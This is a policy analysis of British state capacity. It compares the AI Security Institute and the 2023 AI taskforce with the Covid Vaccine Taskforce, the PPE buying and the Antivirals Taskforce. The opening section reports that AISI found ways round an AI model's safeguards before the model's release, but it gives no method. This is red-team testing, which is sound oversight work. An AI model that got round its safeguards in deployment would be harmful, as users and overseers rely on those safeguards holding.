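AISI also needs the companies to act on what it finds, not just to give it access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) described a session on 13 October in which MPs questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about their work with the institute. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reported two promises from that session. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said that if AISI or an intelligence agency warned that a model was dangerous,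 the company would check at once and could halt the model's training or release. Lord Booth Smith of Anthropic said the company would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing.

Both men added that they could not always switch off a model running on another company's computers. Booth Smith's promise also leaves Anthropic to decide what evidence is convincing. A peer said in June that Anthropic released Fable 5 after AISI had found ways round its safeguards. If that is right, the company has already weighed such evidence once and gone ahead.

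### Whether money would have made the difference

The most important thing the AI unit lacks seems to be the VTF's purchasing power. Britain could have sued a drug company that took its money and sent the doses elsewhere, whereas an AI company can stop cooperating with AISI without breaking a contract or losing a big customer. The VTF could also threaten to buy from someone else. If AISI stopped testing a company's model, the company would lose a useful free service but could go to other testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI faces growing competition from American non-profits and other public bodies.

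Mythos is the best counterexample to that argument. Germany and Japan have larger economies than Britain and are potentially bigger customers, but their governments did not get the model in April. Coleman and Lawrence say AISI got it because of its technical expertise, but Britain's close intelligence relationship with the United States and AISI's earlier work with Anthropic may also have helped.

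No government is known to have tried to buy early access on a large scale, so it is also hard to say that expertise secured access that money could not have bought.

The events of June and September weaken both arguments. Foreign customers who were paying for Fable 5 lost access to it, and so did AISI, despite its expertise. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep serving those customers, but it had to obey the US government. A British order worth billions of pounds might have given Anthropic more reason to lobby Washington, but the company would still have had to comply with the controls.

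The VTF had worried about the same danger in 2020. Officials called it vaccine nationalism, meaning that a government might keep vaccines for its own people or ban their export. BEIS paid for British factories partly to reduce that risk. On this view, the AI unit's main disadvantage is that Britain has no domestic supply. The closest it has is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company. The only model Narayan named in October was Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, while press reports of the White House request had named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

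Coleman and Lawrence want something closer to the VTF's advance orders. American AI companies are short of sites and electricity for data centres, and face political opposition to building them at home. Britain could offer good terms for hosting data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to advanced models. With money invested in Britain and contracts to honour, the companies would have a reason to argue Britain's case in Washington. Coleman and Lawrence also want enough computing capacity under British control to keep essential services running in an emergency, with openly available models as a substitute.

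Their own evidence suggests the first part would be hard. They cite an estimate by Carnegie Endowment researchers that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19 per cent less in Britain than in America, mostly because connecting it to the grid takes ten months longer. Britain would have to fix that or pay companies to put up with it before it had much to trade. The plan would also replace one dependence with another if Washington could still overrule the contracts.

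The other possible substitute for money is a law that turns a company's promise of model access into a duty. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of such a power second among ten gaps in Britain's rules. The law would have been useful if Anthropic had simply changed its mind. It would be much weaker against an instruction from the White House, because the company could obey Washington and keep the model off the British market. Parliament could therefore expect the most cooperation on models that companies want to sell in Britain, and the least on models like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to selected American organisations.

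## How strong the evidence for the taskforce method is

Ministers borrowed from the VTF in 2023, and again in 2026, on the assumption that its methods had produced its results. Few people dispute the results, but the assumption is harder to check, because Britain had only one Vaccine Taskforce, in one pandemic, and no ordinary ministry doing the same job at the same time to compare it with.

### What the official evaluations found

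The National Audit Office examined the vaccine programme in December 2020 and again in February 2022. Vaccinations had only just begun at the time of the first examination, so the auditors could describe the contracts and how ministers approved them but had few outcomes to judge. They had more evidence the second time. The UK government's review of the VTF quotes their finding that England had wasted 4 per cent of its vaccine doses up to the end of October 2021. Because the early vaccines had short shelf lives, this suggests that the VTF and the NHS matched deliveries to demand well.

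In the same review, the government attributed the VTF's success to outside expertise, quick approval of spending, close work with suppliers and attention from the top of government. Officials briefed Boris Johnson on vaccines every week, and from December 2020 to April 2021 the VTF's delivery teams met the suppliers' teams every day. But the government also listed causes that had little to do with the VTF. Companies stood to make a lot of money from a working vaccine, and many of them started manufacturing before any government had signed a contract. Oxford's scientists also had a head start, because the government had supported their vaccine technology since 2016.

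The most independent verdict comes from the public inquiry into the pandemic, which a former judge chairs. She published her report on vaccines on 16 April 2026, the fourth of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports*. Baroness Hallett, in *Module 4 Chair’s Statement*, attributed the success to six things:

- decades of earlier research, including work on mRNA vaccines that scientists had often intended for cancer
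- Britain's science and its system for running clinical trials
- existing networks of experts, such as the UK Vaccine Network
- the temporary taskforces, especially the VTF
- the government's willingness to fund vaccines at risk
- a new approach to authorising vaccines at the medicines regulator.

Hallett did not rank the six or estimate how much each contributed. The first three existed before the pandemic, and the regulator made its own decisions. Carroll and colleagues, who give the VTF a great deal of credit, stress that it never took part in judging whether a vaccine was safe or effective.

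She supports the taskforce method and wants pandemic plans to include the rapid creation of specialist taskforces for vaccines and for drugs. However, one of her five formal recommendations is a standing panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee the country's readiness, which suggests she doesn't think a temporary unit is enough.

### Lives saved

Hallett cited a study estimating that COVID-19 vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England and over 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023, counting only people aged 25 or older. The government's review gives a figure of 123,100 for England up to 17 September 2020. The year must be a mistake, probably for 2021, because nobody in Britain had received an approved vaccine by then. The shorter period explains at least part of the gap between the two estimates.

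These estimates cover everything the vaccines achieved, which is much more than the VTF achieved. Without the VTF, Britain would probably still have obtained vaccines, as other rich countries did, but later or in smaller quantities. The VTF deserves credit for the lives that the earlier or larger supply saved. Spread evenly over the 27 months from the first vaccination to March 2023, the 450,000 lives come to about 17,000 a month, so a unit that brought the whole programme forward by a month might have saved about that many. The true figure could be much higher or lower, since a month's delay matters more during a wave of infections than between waves.

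Nobody knows how many weeks the VTF gained. The best available clue is how quickly other buyers moved.

### How Britain compared with other buyers

The government's review lists when several countries and the European Union reached deals with the three developers whose vaccines Britain used most.

| Buyer | Oxford-AstraZeneca | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 17 May 2020 | 20 July 2020 | 30 November 2020 |
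| United States | 20 May 2020 | 22 July 2020 | 11 August 2020 |
| Canada | 25 September 2020 | 5 August 2020 | 5 August 2020 |
| European Union | 14 August 2020 | 11 November 2020 | 25 November 2020 |
| Israel | 20 November 2020 | 13 November 2020 | 17 June 2020 |

Britain was the first to reach a deal for two of the vaccines, but it was only three days ahead of the United States on one and two days ahead on the other. It was the last of the five buyers to reach a deal with Moderna, more than five months after Israel. Some of the dates are also hard to compare. The British date for AstraZeneca is for the outline agreement, which came three months before the contract. Another part of the same government review dates Britain's Moderna deal to 16 November, which would put Britain ahead of the EU.

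The American dates do not count against the taskforce method, since the United States had its own special programme, Operation Warp Speed. The European dates are better evidence for the VTF. The EU, negotiating jointly for its member states, reached its agreement with Pfizer almost four months after Britain but began vaccinating less than three weeks after Britain. Britain's lead in the number of people vaccinated grew much larger over the following months, which fits the idea that early orders brought more doses.

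Israel also reached its deal with Pfizer almost four months after Britain, yet in early 2021 it vaccinated its population faster than any other country. It is small, had good medical records and agreed to share data with Pfizer. An early contract clearly helped, but a country could make up for a late one.

The government claims in one part of the review that Britain gave the first regulated vaccination in the world outside a trial, and in another part that this was only the first in the western world. The narrower claim is safer, since Russia and China had already begun giving people their own vaccines.

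#### Buying several vaccines

The record supports buying a range of vaccines more strongly than it supports any particular way of organising the buyers. The regulator eventually approved all seven of the VTF's original vaccines: two by the end of 2020, two more by the end of May 2021, and the other three during 2022. A government that picked one of the seven at random would have had a 2 in 7 chance of having an approved vaccine by the end of 2020, whereas Britain had two because it bought all seven.

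An eighth choice failed. In February 2021 the VTF reached an outline agreement, with nothing paid upfront, for 50 million doses from the German company CureVac, which withdrew its vaccine after seeing the trial results.

An ordinary ministry with the same money and the same permission to lose it could in theory have bought the same vaccines. Supporters of the Vaccine Taskforce would answer that it would never have dared, or would have taken too long to ask. They may well be right, but we can't tell from the record of the purchases.

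### Factories that the emergency did not need

The VTF's record is weakest on manufacturing. The danger of vaccine nationalism was one reason for having factories in Britain, and Alexandra Jones, a senior BEIS official, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that another was that the Oxford vaccine looked promising. A key part of the plan was the Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre (VMIC) at Harwell in Oxfordshire.

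The government announced £93 million for VMIC in May 2020 and another £48 million in March 2021. In April 2022 VMIC's board decided to sell it to Catalent, a multinational company. The VTF also spent £127.3 million on a site in Braintree and £26.5 million on mRNA manufacturing in Darlington. The government intended all three to make vaccines during the pandemic, but Oxford Biomedica and foreign factories met the demand without them.

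The four sums total about £295 million. If they are all part of the £405 million that the VTF spent on manufacturing, almost three-quarters of that spending went to sites that were not ready in time or not needed. According to Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice's *Closing Submissions For Module 4* (2025), Clive Dix, a former chair of the VTF, also told the inquiry about a failed attempt to get GSK and the government to agree on making COVID-19 vaccines in Britain.

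The VTF could not know in 2020 which factories it would need, and spare capacity is a form of insurance, like spare vaccines. Some of the investment may still prove useful. The Braintree site is now used for cell and gene therapies, and the government counts more than £500 million of private investment in British vaccine manufacturing since the start of the pandemic, though companies might have made some of it anyway. But a unit built for speed was not obviously the right one to plan factories that take years to build. It was also slow to involve the public health bodies, which suggests a similar weakness in work that other organisations would have to continue.

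### Buying protective equipment

The VTF was one of several British programmes that bent the rules in 2020, and anyone who studies it alone will tend to conclude that bending the rules works. NHS Test and Trace also bent them, and its record was disappointing, as the discussion of direct appointments noted. The buying of personal protective equipment (PPE), the masks, gowns and gloves for health workers, went much worse.

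The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on emergency buying on 14 July 2026. Its *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026) puts spending on PPE, ventilators and testing equipment at about £42.3 billion between January 2020 and June 2022. About £15 billion of that went on PPE, and the government and the devolved administrations wasted almost £10 billion, or roughly two-thirds, of the PPE spending.

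Officials had also set up a High Priority Lane, a faster route for some offers of equipment, which tended to favour suppliers connected to the government. Hallett found that a lack of preparation had caused this, not ill intent, but that the government should not have set up the lane and should not do so again. She has held back a chapter on one supplier, PPE Medpro, while criminal investigations continue.

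| Programme | Change to ordinary rules | Specialist knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTF | Higher spending limits, payment before approval | Industry experts in senior roles | Vaccinations from December 2020 |
| PPE buying | Emergency buying, High Priority Lane | Too few officials skilled in emergency buying | Almost £10 billion wasted |
| Antivirals Taskforce | Purchase of drugs before approval | Expert committee, few scientists among officials | Two drugs ordered before winter, in smaller quantities than its chair wanted |

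The PPE buyers had a harder job in some ways. They faced a huge number of possible suppliers while prices were rising out of control, and they lacked good data on hospitals' stock and usage. The VTF could examine its candidates on paper and then negotiate with a handful of companies. It also had people who could tell a good offer from a bad one. That difference probably explains more about the results than the bending of the rules, which happened in both cases and speeds up bad purchases as well as good ones.

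Both programmes over-ordered, so the word "wasted" overstates the difference between them. The VTF ordered far more doses than Britain used, but it could reduce or cancel several contracts and give away many of the surplus doses.

### The Antivirals Taskforce

The closest comparison with the VTF is the Antivirals Taskforce. The government wanted drugs that COVID-19 patients could take at home to stop the virus from multiplying. Eddie Gray (2025), a former head of GSK's European pharmaceutical business, chaired the taskforce from June 2021 to April 2022. In a long witness statement to the inquiry, he said he understood that the health ministry wanted it to follow a similar path to the VTF.

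Like the VTF, the Antivirals Taskforce had an outside chair from the industry, a definite goal and a steering committee that combined experts with officials. Two of the VTF's negotiators worked for it, including Stuart Carroll, later the first author of the study of the VTF's success. Johnson had promised two antivirals by winter.

Gray told Matt Hancock, the Health Secretary, that he could start in early April, which left 30 weeks until November. The ministry required a written application and an interview, then argued with him over his letter of appointment. He felt officials kept trying to dilute his authority over them. He started on 1 June, when about a quarter of the time had gone. In his view, the ministry was wrong to accept a certain loss of two months to avoid the small risk of overlooking a better candidate.

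#### The argument about money

The Treasury approved £621.5 million for the Antivirals Taskforce in June 2021. Officials had based the sum on what Britain paid in 2008 and 2009 for flu drugs, which were already on the market and fairly cheap. The new drugs were still in trials, and that month the American government agreed to pay $700 a course for one of them, molnupiravir. The taskforce's first recommendation, which assumed very wide use, came to £11.5 billion.

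It then narrowed its plans to people at high risk. On 30 August Gray advised buying 1.8 million courses of molnupiravir and 250,000 of Pfizer's Paxlovid. While the health ministry and the Treasury argued over the amount, he came to believe that officials were looking for a number the Treasury would accept instead of working out how much the country needed. He began writing directly to the Health Secretary, and on 15 September he wrote to Johnson. Downing Street approved 480,000 courses of molnupiravir eleven days later. With the Paxlovid, Britain had ordered 730,000 courses, just over a third of what Gray had recommended.

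The government then changed its mind because of the Omicron variant. The Health Secretary asked for more on 26 November, and on 22 December the government announced another 4.25 million courses, almost six times the first order. The taskforce and its chair were the same as before, but ministers were more frightened.

Gray's unit met its target of buying two antivirals before winter, but it was slower and less well funded than the VTF. Gray found only one person with a PhD among its 80 or 90 staff. He reported to the Health Secretary, whereas Bingham had reported to the Prime Minister. The unit struggled without the VTF's particular arrangements, which supports the view that those arrangements mattered.

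But the circumstances had also changed by mid-2021. Vaccines were working, and Treasury officials had good reason to ask how many more billions the pandemic should cost. Sajid Javid, who replaced Hancock that June, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that there was less interest, including in the Treasury, in anything other than vaccines. Even an exact copy of the VTF might therefore have had to fight for money.

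It is also unclear whether Gray's advice was better than the Treasury's. The PANORAMIC study, which tested antivirals in a largely vaccinated population, found that they shortened the illness but did not reduce hospital admissions or deaths. Gray thinks the smaller order did no harm, but he credits luck in how the virus evolved. A government that praises the VTF's boldness over vaccines only because it turned out well would also have to praise the Treasury's caution over antivirals.

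If the government was too cautious, people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines bore much of the harm. Bingham told the inquiry that the government had deprioritised them, although her instructions were to protect the whole population. Clinically Vulnerable Families, which represents them, called her and Dix "the gold standard of independence and impact". The group had no obvious reason to flatter the VTF, though praising the vaccine programme strengthened its complaint about everything else.

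### Praise from people who were there

Many of the best-known accounts of why the VTF worked come from people who ran or advised it. Bingham told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that Whitehall had been in charge until its lack of the necessary skills became clear. She is probably right about the skills, but she is describing the problem she was brought in to solve. Richard Sykes, who wrote the favourable 2020 review of the VTF's strategy, chaired the VTF from 2021. Carroll, as he disclosed in his article, now works for Moderna, one of the VTF's suppliers.

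The accounts may still be true. Insiders know things that outsiders cannot, such as how a meeting really went, and several of them also criticised the VTF. But a person inside a successful team sees everything the team did and tends to think all of it mattered. Carroll and colleagues write that each feature they describe was "necessary" for success, which one successful case can't show. To know whether the unit needed its flat structure, for instance, one would have to compare it with a similar unit that had more layers of management.

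Gray is also an insider. His account of slow officials and a powerful Treasury explains why he got less than he wanted, and the officials would probably give a different one. But he gave his evidence under the inquiry's rules and attached the emails he sent at the time, so others can check much of what he said.

### The argument over government by taskforce

In January 2026 Darren Jones, then chief secretary to the Prime Minister, announced that he would set up taskforces for the government's most urgent problems. They would hire more flexibly, buy more quickly and skip some approvals. Each would have a direct line to Downing Street and a sponsoring minister in the Cabinet Office. Jones gave the VTF and the turnaround of the passport office as examples. He had not yet decided which problems the taskforces would tackle, and expected ministers to compete for them.

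He spoke at the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works. In the institute's published reply, *Government taskforces are not a long-term solution*, Hannah Keenan welcomed several of his plans for the Civil Service but doubted that the same lesson could be drawn from the VTF and the passport office. The VTF had needed outside experts and a willingness to take large risks, whereas Abi Tierney, who ran the passport office, improved it by studying its faulty systems in detail. Keenan also pointed out that the PPE scandal, like the VTF's success, came from working outside normal rules.

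She mainly objects that a taskforce leaves the ordinary system unchanged. If officials can only get something done by escaping the approval rules, she argues, the government ought to change the rules for everybody. She accepts that it could use taskforces for a few well-defined problems while it carries out longer reforms, but worries that ministers will spend their limited time on the taskforces. Carroll and colleagues, who coined the term "taskforcification" as a warning, would like government to adopt the VTF's clear mission and careful choice of staff without necessarily creating new units. They also object that the Treasury's spending guidance treats risk as another word for harm.

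Supporters of taskforces can reply to Keenan that some problems cannot wait for general reform. Keenan quotes Bingham's complaint about Whitehall's attachment to slow and wasteful procedures, and Gray's lost two months are a good example. General reform of hiring would have come far too late to help either Bingham or Gray. Supporters can also argue that a successful taskforce shows the rest of government what is possible, although the Antivirals Taskforce suggests that one ministry does not easily learn this from another, even in the same pandemic.

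The argument depends partly on whether many units can have priority at once. The VTF got quick answers from the Treasury and the Prime Minister because other work waited. If ten units had the same direct line, each would get less of the Prime Minister's time. Skilled negotiators are also in limited supply, as the health ministry found when it borrowed the VTF's. But faster hiring and higher spending limits are not scarce in this way, and the government could give them to every ministry. Jones's promises are therefore better treated separately, since the Prime Minister's attention only works for a few units, while the other freedoms could be part of the wider reform that Keenan wants.

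### What can be said about the 2023 AI taskforce

The AI taskforce's speed is documented. It had a research team within eleven weeks of Ian Hogarth's appointment. Most of the details come from Hogarth's own progress report, so the evidence again comes mainly from an insider. However, he named many of his recruits, and anyone could check that they had joined.

No comparison case shows what an ordinary DSIT directorate would have done with £100 million and the same deadline. It might have advertised jobs in June and still been interviewing when the Bletchley summit opened. Or the summit and Rishi Sunak's interest might have pushed it to borrow researchers from universities as quickly as the taskforce did.

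The United States offers a partial comparison, because it put its equivalent body inside an existing standards agency. But the American body has had far less money, worked in a different political climate and been closer to the AI companies, so any difference in results could have several causes.

The institute's own history is a little more helpful. From November 2023 it was formally an ordinary directorate, though it kept special rules on pay and recruitment. It did most of its hiring and nearly all its testing in that form. This suggests that money and hiring exceptions can work without the rest of a taskforce, at least once a first team exists, but it doesn't show that a directorate could have built that team from nothing.

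The government could still gather some evidence. Its records should show how long the taskforce took to fill each post and get each contract approved, and it could compare those times with the times for other new DSIT teams in 2023. The comparison would show how much faster the taskforce was, but it would not separate the effect of the taskforce's form from the effect of Sunak's interest unless he took a similar interest in one of the other teams.
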